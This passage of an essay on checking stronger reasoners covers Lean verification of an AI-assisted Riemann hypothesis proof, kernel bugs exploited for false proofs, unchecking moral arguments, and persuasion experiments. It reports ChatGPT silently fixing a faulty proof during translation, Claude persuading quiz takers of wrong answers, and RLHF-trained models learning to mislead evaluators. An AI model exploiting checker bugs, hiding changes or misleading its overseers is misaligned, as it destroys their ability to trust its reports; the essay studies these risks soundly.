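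To exclude such tricks, the Lean community wrote a separate file containing only the Riemann hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. One was Lean's *Comparator*, which runs submitted proofs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage, to judge them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

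Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the exported file. Because that file contains only data, malicious code in the original library could not interfere. In Rubinstein's run, an independent kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a proof of the same theorems that is about 76,000 lines long, and six kernels accepted it too.

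### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Two kernels, Lean's official one and nanoda, accepted the proof even though it was false.

The bug came from a missing check on certain definitions, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users define new types by listing the ways to build their members. Such a definition can be nested, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by first generating a simpler auxiliary one. If the rules for building members didn't use a parameter, it disappeared at this stage and the kernel never checked it. An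 attacker could put a meaningless expression in that parameter's place and use it to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but the week-old version that passed Kumar's proof had an unrelated bug that made it accept the unchecked expression. Kumar thought the overlap between the two bugs was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

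A kernel bug is a different kind of risk from the soundness error of an interactive proof, because a kernel's checks are not random. A prover that finds a bug can exploit it every time, and a more capable prover is better at finding bugs. We also can't multiply the failure rates of two kernels as if they were independent, because the prover can look for an invalid proof that both accept.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models brought a short spike in discoveries of such bugs that year. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof would exploit one on its own initiative. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being told to.

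Lawrence Paulson, who created the older proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Isabelle's kernel implements only a few basic principles. Its developers built features such as recursive data types on top of those principles, so a mistake in one of these features can't produce a contradiction. Lean handles such definitions inside the kernel. Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers, since he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel missed.

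Two days later, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found more mistakes in the Lean kernel by searching it with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's complaint about size is harder to dismiss, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

Some false proofs in Lean do not involve the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof uses a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the entire text. Together, the two results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

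This trick only works if the proof is allowed to treat the compiled program's output as true. Lean records that assumption as an additional axiom, which anyone who prints the list of axioms will see next to the three standard ones. Rubinstein's check would have caught the same trick in Alpöge's proof.

### A checker with its own proof

Breitner responded to the kernel bugs by trying to build a checker with a proof of its own reliability. His first attempt, begun on 30 July, used set theory to justify every step of each proof as it checked it, and was too slow for practical use. His second attempt became con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and the proof of its reliability, under Breitner's close supervision.

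The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as sets in a way that makes the theorems true. A contradiction can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept one. Con-leche is also fast. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel.

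The guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

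The guarantee is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But con-leche would accept a falsehood only if it had a flaw of its own and a bug in the official kernel had let a faulty proof about con-leche through. That is much less likely than a single programming mistake in one kernel.

### The formalisation gap

None of this helps when the formal statement differs from what people meant by the informal one. Buzzard's first question is about this possible difference, called the formalisation gap. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the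 paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that the kernel has checked the paper's main theorem.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem says that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). The written proof squared the wrong factor, giving (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is −1 when *x* is 0. ChatGPT corrected the mistake without flagging it and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the written proof was sound.

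They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof, published in September, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof uses a different infinite series. The formal version of a bound on pressure also contains a quantity that the written version does not.

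Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in other work, because Lean has not checked that lemma. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. But a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version, which is the only comparison needed to decide whether to believe the theorem.

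### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing them is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks he doesn't know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He takes this standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing that he could still doubt. The standard is too strict for most of life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can follow it because their objects are abstract.

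The philosopher John Hardwig doubted that researchers in any field could avoid relying on others. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone, so each had to rely on what others reported. If knowing something requires having all the evidence yourself, then nobody knew the result. Hardwig thought it more sensible to say either that people can know things from evidence that others hold, or that the group as a whole knows them. Mathematicians are in a similar position whenever they use a theorem whose proof they haven't read. On this view, Friedman may be right that trusting Lean means relying on an authority, but that alone is no reason to doubt a result Lean has checked.

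What matters more is who or what the authority is. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the checks in November 2026 relies on the following:

- Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function mean what mathematicians mean by them. Experts wrote and vetted these for general use, and anyone who learns Lean can read them.
- Lean's logic and its three standard axioms are consistent. Hales cites work from 1997 showing that a version of this logic can be translated into ordinary set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets.
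- At least one of the kernels worked correctly, along with the compiler and the computer that ran it.
- The export tool copied the theorem and its proof faithfully. The external checkers all read the exported file, so adding more of them does little to guard against a mistake here.
- The people who ran the checks reported what they saw. Dozens of them did so, and Rubinstein has published his scripts for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

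The reader has to trust definitions, software and people, nearly all of which were in place before the proof existed, but doesn't have to rely on Alpöge's or Claude's honesty. The reader does rely on Claude indirectly, because Claude wrote con-leche, but the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof.

The formula for a passed check can account for the chance that these safeguards fail. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a prover with a false claim would get past them all one time in 1,000. If the prover takes the true side only one time in ten, passing still has a likelihood ratio of about 111, provided that a prover on the true side always has a proof to offer. That condition is unrealistic for a famous open problem. If a prover on the true side could find a proof only one time in 20, the ratio would drop to about 6. A surprising result therefore needs a more reliable check than a routine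 one, and this is a good reason to check a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with half a dozen kernels. But the figure of one in 1,000 is a judgement about software and people, and nobody can prove it the way they can prove the error bound for sum-check.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Friedman has another concern that better software would not address. He describes mathematics as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it, with Lean as a mechanised version of the sceptic. When the sceptic is a person, resisting the claim also produces understanding. He borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can't cross a circle at more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and by failing will begin to see why the claim is true. Being told that a kernel has accepted the proof doesn't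 give a reader that kind of understanding.

Mathematicians are in this position with the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put Alpöge's last. Two days later Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from the bound on sums over primes, but it reduces that bound to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the bound unproved. Readers can therefore follow why the bound would imply the hypothesis, but they still depend on the Lean proof for the bound itself.

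In 2020, before AI systems wrote proofs, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof. According to slides from the Lean developers, the team that verified the proof also simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze himself understood the argument before the computer removed his remaining doubts, so this case is milder than that of Alpöge's proof, where certainty came before understanding.

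For some purposes that is enough. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Programmers can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about theta lifts. Alpöge expects his method to settle an even more general version of the hypothesis, but mathematicians who want to work on that will need to understand the proof.

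## Why is there no comparable check for moral arguments?

Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already agreed on the axioms, the definitions and what counts as a valid step. Suppose the charity's AI adviser sets out its case for future generations just as explicitly:

1. A person's suffering matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. Spending the charity's money on preventing future disasters will, on average, prevent more suffering than spending it on people alive now.
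3. If suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, a charity ought to spend its money where it will prevent the most suffering.
4. So the charity ought to spend its money on preventing future disasters.

A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the three premises. The second premise is a factual claim, though a hard one to test. The first and third are moral claims about what matters and what a charity ought to do. The argument doesn't derive them from anything else, so the trustee has to judge them in some way other than checking the logic.

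### Premises that an opponent can deny

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher Chalmers traces the slow progress of his field partly to its starting points. Proofs and experiments start from premises that nearly all specialists accept, and they often reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers share some premises too, but these rarely lead to strong conclusions on their own. Almost every argument for such a conclusion needs a further premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. A trustee who thinks that charities owe more to people alive now can deny the third premise above without making a blunder comparable to denying an axiom of arithmetic.

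In 2009 Chalmers and a colleague surveyed philosophers at 99 leading departments. On the basic principles of ethics, 26% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, 24% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The remaining 32% gave some other answer. The philosophers agreed more about a particular case. 68% favoured diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and only 8% were against. Chalmers compares this record with progress on the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912.

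One reply is that mathematics also rests on unproved assumptions. The axiom of choice is one, so a proof that uses it establishes its conclusion only if the axiom is true. Mathematicians even disagree about some candidates for new axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Cohen showed that it can be neither refuted nor proved from the standard axioms, and experts still argue about whether it is true.

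This reply shows that certainty about premises doesn't separate the two fields, but they differ greatly in how much agreement they have. One participant in a 2015 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports points out that mathematicians agree on an enormous number of propositions and dispute very few, while the reverse is true of moral philosophers.

For someone checking a stronger reasoner's work, it also matters who chose the premises, and when. Lean's three standard axioms were in place long before Alpöge's proof, but a moral adviser can bring new premises to every argument. If it can search through thousands of plausible-sounding principles, it can pick the ones that support a given conclusion. Mathematicians ordinarily call a theorem proved if it follows from the accepted axioms. But the trustee has to spend the money one way or the other, so it isn't enough to know what would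 be right if the first and third premises were true.

Some moral premises command wide agreement. In *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, Kornblith discusses the work of the philosopher Sarah McGrath and writes that people can know that rape is wrong without sophisticated reflection on moral principles. An adviser could safely start from such premises, but they are almost no help in deciding how to divide a charity's budget between the living and the unborn.

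Agreement also accumulates more slowly in philosophy. Mathematicians use one another's theorems as premises, often without reading the proofs. Philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' results for granted, according to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), and some people have suggested that doing so is contrary to philosophy. Readers of a new moral argument therefore tend to judge for themselves everything it depends on.

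### Words without agreed definitions

Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have come to agree on at least one large moral question, whether all people are equal. But the trustee can accept that all people are equal and still wonder whether "people" includes those who don't exist yet. *Moral Realism* (2014) describes a more general version of this difficulty. People give up attractive opportunities and even face death because they think it would be wrong not to, yet they find it very hard to say what they are thinking when they think an act is wrong.

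Mathematicians can close the formalisation gap for the Riemann hypothesis because they already know what they mean by the zeta function. A moral term may have no precise meaning for a formal definition to match. Suppose an adviser defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs by telling them falsehoods. A program with access to the facts could then check a conversation for manipulation. But the definition doesn't cover an adviser that tells only truths and omits everything that counts against its case. Most people would call that manipulative, at least in flagrant cases. They would disagree about milder ones, so no revised definition could match what everybody meant.

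In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, uses manipulation as a leading example of a concept that people care about but understand poorly. He writes that brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but that emotional rhetoric is much less clear. An AI system trying to avoid manipulating people might not be able to settle the matter by asking them, because it might foresee that they will give opposite answers depending on how it describes the situation. It would then have to decide which description was the manipulative one before it could ask.

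### Considerations that someone has to weigh

If a conclusion follows deductively from three premises, adding a fourth can't stop it from following. In most everyday moral reasoning, though, new information can change the conclusion without making any earlier premise false. If you've promised to meet a friend, you have a good reason to go. If you pass someone on the way who is hurt and needs help, the promise still counts for something, but you have a stronger reason to stop.

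The listener therefore needs to know that the adviser has left out nothing important and has weighed each consideration correctly. The adviser can't point to anything that would prove there are no important omissions, just as a programmer can't point to the absence of bugs.

The weights are no easier to check. Suppose the trustee can help 1,000 people alive today, or can fund a project with a 1% chance of helping a million people in the future to the same degree. The project helps 10,000 people on average, ten times as many. It is the better choice only if a future person counts for more than a tenth as much as a living one. Two trustees can agree on the size and likelihood of the benefits and still choose differently, because one of them thinks the charity has much stronger duties to the living. The arithmetic does not determine how much a future person should count, even when a more capable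 adviser does it.

The adviser could turn the weighing into a deduction by adding a premise such as "a future person counts exactly as much as a living one". A computer could then check the argument, but only because the whole disagreement would now be about whether to accept that premise.

### No observation that settles the matter

Scientists also weigh evidence and argue about definitions, but observations eventually rule out many of their mistakes. If the charity funds flood defences, it can later test the adviser's factual premise by counting how many homes flooded. But it can't find out that way whether a charity ought to prevent as much suffering as possible.

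Carlsmith thinks this makes ethics harder to evaluate than other kinds of conceptual research, by which he means research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily test. Nobody can check a forecast about the next decade today, but researchers can grade the same forecaster's predictions for next month, or predictions from years ago. Engineers can try out a method of arguing that an AI system is safe on systems that couldn't do much harm. Ethics has no easier cases of this kind, because nobody ever gets empirical feedback on moral answers. Researchers can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but these observations don't establish whether people have agreed on the right answer.

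The same lack of feedback makes it hard to judge the adviser. In most fields, people who can't assess an argument can look at the arguer's record instead. Nguyen describes how this works in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has got their car to start. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and its licences. They can check particle physics less directly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and everyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

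Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can apply and no link to another field that has one. Only people who already have some expertise in such a field can recognise its experts. Nguyen thinks morality is one of the most likely examples. Moral expertise produces good moral advice, but someone with bad moral judgement won't recognise it as good. No field outside morality seems to depend on moral results the way reactors depend on physics.

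When Nguyen wrote, number theory also seemed to lack such a test, because outsiders couldn't tell a good proof from machine-generated nonsense. Outsiders can now check proofs with proof assistants, but nobody has built anything similar for ethics.

McGrath had described the same gap in a passage that Nguyen quotes, writing that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam" for finding out whose moral vision is faulty. An eye exam works because patients and opticians agree on which letters are on the chart. Two people who disagree about abortion can't settle whose moral judgment is better by testing each other on euthanasia, because they may well disagree about that too. Cholbi, another philosopher, argues that even the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is true. If that is right, people would have to settle part of ethics before they could design a test for moral expertise.

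McGrath concludes that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong than those who disagree with us. She doesn't extend this to all of morality and, as Kornblith notes, assumes that people have a great deal of moral knowledge. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* disputes her conclusion even for some controversial questions, arguing that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality are in a position to reject it. This may well be true, but their opponents would have to accept the same account of who is better placed to judge, and they are unlikely to.

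McGrath also asked why people find it suspicious to take someone else's word on a moral question when they happily do so in other fields. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that deferring to someone no better placed than you is suspicious in any field. If people can't identify anyone with better moral judgement than their own, they will see every moral adviser as a peer. On this explanation, a suspicious trustee isn't being irrational, even if the adviser is wiser.

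### Choosing an adviser by agreement

Cholbi had earlier argued that moral advice is useless, because only people who lack moral expertise need it, and they can't tell who has that expertise. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees. Someone who is generally perceptive but knows that they often misjudge what is racially offensive can ask a friend who has proved sensible about other moral matters. A student may notice that a teacher's objections regularly turn out, on reflection, to be better than the student's own first thoughts. The student then has a reason to rate the teacher's judgement above their own, even though they used only their own judgement to assess the teacher's.

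Testing advisers against one's own moral judgement helps only people whose judgement is already fairly good. Suppose a listener asks two advisers a long list of yes-or-no moral questions and chooses the one who agrees with the listener more often. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and everyone makes mistakes independently. If the listener is right 80% of the time, they will agree with the better adviser on 74% of the questions and with the worse one on 56%, so they will probably choose well. If the listener is right only 40% of the time, they will agree with the better adviser on 42% and with the worse one on 48%, so the worse adviser will look more reliable.

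Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes their views worse, and then use those worse views to choose the next one. This can happen even if everyone is honest and the listener tests each adviser carefully, because the listener judges advisers by moral views that are already wrong.

### Reasoning backwards from the conclusion

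The trustee can accept the adviser's premises one by one, only then see the conclusion they imply, and still reject it. A valid argument shows that a person can't consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

Suppose the trustee is 90% confident of each of the three premises. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 30%, so they should be at least 70% confident of the conclusion. If they had given the conclusion only a 20% chance, they have to change some of these numbers. They can raise their confidence in the conclusion to 70%, keep it at 20% and doubt the premises more, until the doubts add up to at least 80 percentage points instead of 30, or do some of both. Checking that the argument is valid reveals the conflict but doesn't show which numbers to change.

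According to Chalmers, philosophers often work back from a conclusion they reject, see which premise they have to deny, and deny it. The usual outcome is more sophisticated disagreement. In one example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. The simplest form of utilitarianism, in which people should do whatever produces the most welfare, seems to imply that the surgeon should do it. Most people who follow this reasoning reject the theory instead of endorsing the killing. Some utilitarians respond with a two-level theory, in which people should generally live by ordinary moral rules because that has better results.

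Mathematicians sometimes reject axioms because of their consequences too. Gottlob Frege gave up one of his basic laws after Russell derived a contradiction from it. But nobody accepts a contradiction, whereas people differ about which moral conclusions are unacceptable. Mathematicians can also agree on what an axiom implies while disagreeing about whether to accept it. The axiom of choice implies that someone could in principle divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size. A mathematician who dislikes this result may work without the axiom, but will still agree that the axiom implies it.

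As the organ case shows, a single counterexample can refute a general moral principle, much as a pair of factors refutes the claim that 8,633 is prime. This works only if the listener shares the verdict on the case, but for some cases nearly everyone does. When Chalmers asked philosophers for arguments that almost all of them accept, most of the suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view. An adviser can therefore show fairly convincingly that a simple moral theory is wrong, but it has no comparable way to support the theory it recommends.

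Refusing a conclusion is also the trustee's main protection against an adviser who can find a plausible premise for anything. But a trustee who relies on it will reject some sound arguments too. Someone raised to think slavery natural could have dismissed a sound argument for abolition in the same way.

### Nobody has written down the rules of philosophy

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the computer engineer Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. People could try to answer these questions themselves before they build powerful AI, or they could stop technological progress and spend thousands or millions of years reflecting. Dai finds it hard to see any such plan working without something going wrong. Another route is to solve "metaphilosophy", which Dai describes as understanding philosophical reasoning as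 well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and then to program that understanding into an AI.

Logicians worked out explicit rules for checking mathematical proofs over roughly the past century and a half, and a kernel applies those rules. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes a wider pattern in which people used philosophy to work out methods for science and mathematics, and could then answer individual questions with those methods instead of with philosophy. Nobody has yet found such a method for philosophy itself. Explicit rules may not be necessary, since mathematicians checked one another's proofs for two thousand years before anyone had a complete set. But they mostly agreed about whether a given step was valid, and moral philosophers often don't.

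In the same essay Dai calls philosophy "the opposite of math". Any debate in mathematics can end with a proof, sometimes after a round or two of corrections. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough, because a new objection can always reopen the question. Dai compares the process to a machine that can revise its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final output is right. But it never signals that it has finished, so an observer can't tell whether the current answer is the final one. Similarly, when the adviser's case has survived every objection so far, the trustee can't tell whether a later objection will overturn it.

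Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic in the comments on Dai's argument. He expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and thought the large amount of philosophical writing available for training might even help them more with philosophy than with technology. Dai agreed that this could happen, but argued that people don't know how humans became able to do philosophy, so they can't count on AI systems learning it the same way. Dai also asked how anyone would know whether an apparently helpful system was improving human philosophy or making it worse, since in technology experiments would eventually expose the mistake.

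Shah offered one piece of historical evidence, that philosophical progress over the past few centuries seems to have done the world more good than new technology has done harm by putting people in situations they weren't prepared for. But he acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would have inherited the corrupted values, and the change would still look like progress to us.

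### Knowing things without being able to check them

People could know some moral truths without being able to check them. The Forethought essay *Can AI do philosophy?* lists several things that people know but can't directly verify. For example, they know that stars that have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false traces of a longer past. The essay claims that people also know some philosophical truths, such as that average utilitarianism is false. This theory ranks populations by how well off their members are on average, so it implies that if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

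Humans developed the ability to get philosophical questions right even though evolution did not select for it. The essay concludes that whatever gives humans this knowledge could plausibly work in an AI system too, and that developers who aim for philosophical ability should do better than evolution did.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an AI adviser could never know what is right. It gives some reason to think that *q*, the probability in the likelihood ratio that the adviser takes the true side, could become high. But it doesn't help the trustee find out how high *q* is for this adviser. The examples are also easier than the cases where people want moral advice. Practically everyone rejects the leprechaun for the same reasons, and nobody needs a superhuman adviser to know that agony is bad.

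Chalmers says that a person may know a premise that their peers deny, and that an argument from it can give that person knowledge, although a community whose experts seriously disagree doesn't collectively know the answer. A trustee who sees that the adviser's first premise is true may therefore be entitled to act on it. But seeing that a premise is true and being talked into it can feel the same to that trustee, and the other trustees can't tell which has happened.

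The essay's other reply is that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, wrote excellent philosophy, though few of them could have written it. If this holds generally, people could use their judgement to select or train AI systems that do philosophy better than they can.

It probably does hold for a moderate gap in ability. Nguyen's student recognises the teacher's better arguments this way. But readers who admire Parfit's work often reject his conclusions, so they are recognising his skill. The essay itself allows that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, and grading them for skill would then never show which was right. The gap may also become too large. Commenting on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*,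 Dai doubts that human evaluations are safe when a superhuman system is optimising for them. The student trusted the teacher because the teacher's arguments kept seeming better on reflection, and a sufficiently skilled sophist could produce the same experience.

### What are moral claims about?

How serious this problem is depends partly on what, if anything, makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that too. In the 2009 survey, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 28% favoured anti-realism and 16% gave another answer.

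Many realists think that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, so agreement with human judgements is only indirect evidence of what is true. A society whose members all feel that the suffering of foreigners doesn't count could work out principles that fit this feeling, correct a few inconsistencies and reach reflective equilibrium. An adviser who recommended helping only fellow citizens would then pass every test they could devise, because the tests would measure fit with their mistaken judgements. *Can AI do philosophy?* accepts that reasoning might only make a person's views more coherent and leave their mistaken starting points in place.

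Fit with our moral judgements is still some evidence if those judgements are usually right, just as the listener who was right 80% of the time could pick out the better adviser. But no one can measure how often our moral judgements are right without already knowing the moral truth. The realist can argue that our judgements are reliable, but that argument needs premises of its own.

Other philosophers hold that moral truth depends on us. In one version, an act is wrong if we would judge it wrong after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, every good argument, unlimited time and no bias. The trustee is then asking a definite question about what people would conclude under those conditions. *Can AI do philosophy?* treats this as good news, on the ground that an AI system can verify what people would care about in such conditions. Researchers could test a modest version by asking an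 adviser to predict what the trustee will think after a month of reading on both sides, recording the prediction, and comparing it with the result.

A month of reading is far from ideal reflection, however, so a correct prediction about one doesn't establish much about the other. Some researchers hope to treat reflection as a computation that a prover could make claims about, but no one can carry out the full process. The definition may also fail to give a single answer. If the trustee would reach one conclusion after reading the arguments in one order and the opposite conclusion after reading them in reverse, someone has to decide which order is ideal. Two trustees who both reflect perfectly might also reach different conclusions. Finally, as the essay points out, no one can verify that moral truth consists in the results of ideal reflection.

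The third possibility is that there is no moral truth to find, or none on some questions. Carlsmith takes this seriously, which is why he writes of "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection, rather than just good or correct philosophy. Much of philosophy, he observes, extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Someone who asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments is extending moral practices that developed mostly around other questions. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, and different ways of refining the same values may lead to different verdicts. People can still care a great deal that it is done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

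If so, teaching an AI system ethics would be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might arrive at similar methods. Carlsmith expects a sufficiently advanced system to know how humans would extend their concepts. He worries more about whether it will be disposed to extend them that way. Humans also differ, so the developer has to decide whose way of reflecting the system should follow. Dai comments that developers would have to impose one philosophical tradition on everybody, reproduce all the traditions with their contradictions, or find some compromise, and that none of these looks acceptable. Another commenter thinks it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject that method.

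On this view, the trustee can ask whether the adviser is changing the trustee's mind in a way the trustee endorses, but not how likely the adviser is to argue for the true side. Most people would welcome a change of mind that came from learning a new fact or noticing an inconsistency, and would object to one that came from flattery or exhaustion. How a change came about is easier to investigate than moral truth, because someone can read the conversation.

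However, a trustee whom the adviser has just won over will usually approve of how it happened, and a very skilful manipulator would make sure of that. Before the adviser begins to speak, the trustee should therefore write down which kinds of influence they would accept, much as the prover in an interactive proof has to commit to a message before it sees the challenge.

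## What do experiments show about people judging stronger arguers?

Nobody can count how often people accept false moral arguments, because people disagree about which ones are false. With quiz questions or programming tasks, researchers know the answers, so they can compare how often an adviser persuades people of right answers and of wrong ones. These success rates are *s*<sub>T</sub> and *s*<sub>F</sub> in the likelihood-ratio model.

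Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,242 people. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. About a fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, who was either a participant paid to persuade or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

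Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive, but a quiz taker's agreement with it was weaker evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 2.4 for agreement with a person. Even these modest ratios are partly due to quiz takers often knowing the right answer already.

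Claude's arguments for right answers raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points relative to people who took the quiz alone, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 15.1 points. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so the quiz takers would have done about as well with no adviser.

Quiz takers did become more sceptical of Claude. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers barely changed. People followed its advice 60.5% of the time after it had argued against a correct answer they were confident of, down from 72.6%. This worked because they knew some of the answers, whereas a listener who thinks a moral adviser has made a mistake may be wrong about that.

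Claude's lead over the human persuaders may have come partly from its tone. It used more words like "completely" and "totally". When Liu and colleagues considered five features of its language together, this was the only one that still helped to explain the lead. They warn that they only counted words, so something else that accompanies such words may have persuaded people.

### Training a model to win approval

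Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. The rewards usually come from a second program trained to predict what people will like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot a model's mistakes.

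Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to test it. Wen and colleagues checked the answers against those of readers with no time limit, and the programs against a much larger set of tests. They trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

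In all three cases, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the training than before. Evaluators can accept at most 100% of correct answers, so these figures also cap the likelihood ratio of an evaluator's acceptance.

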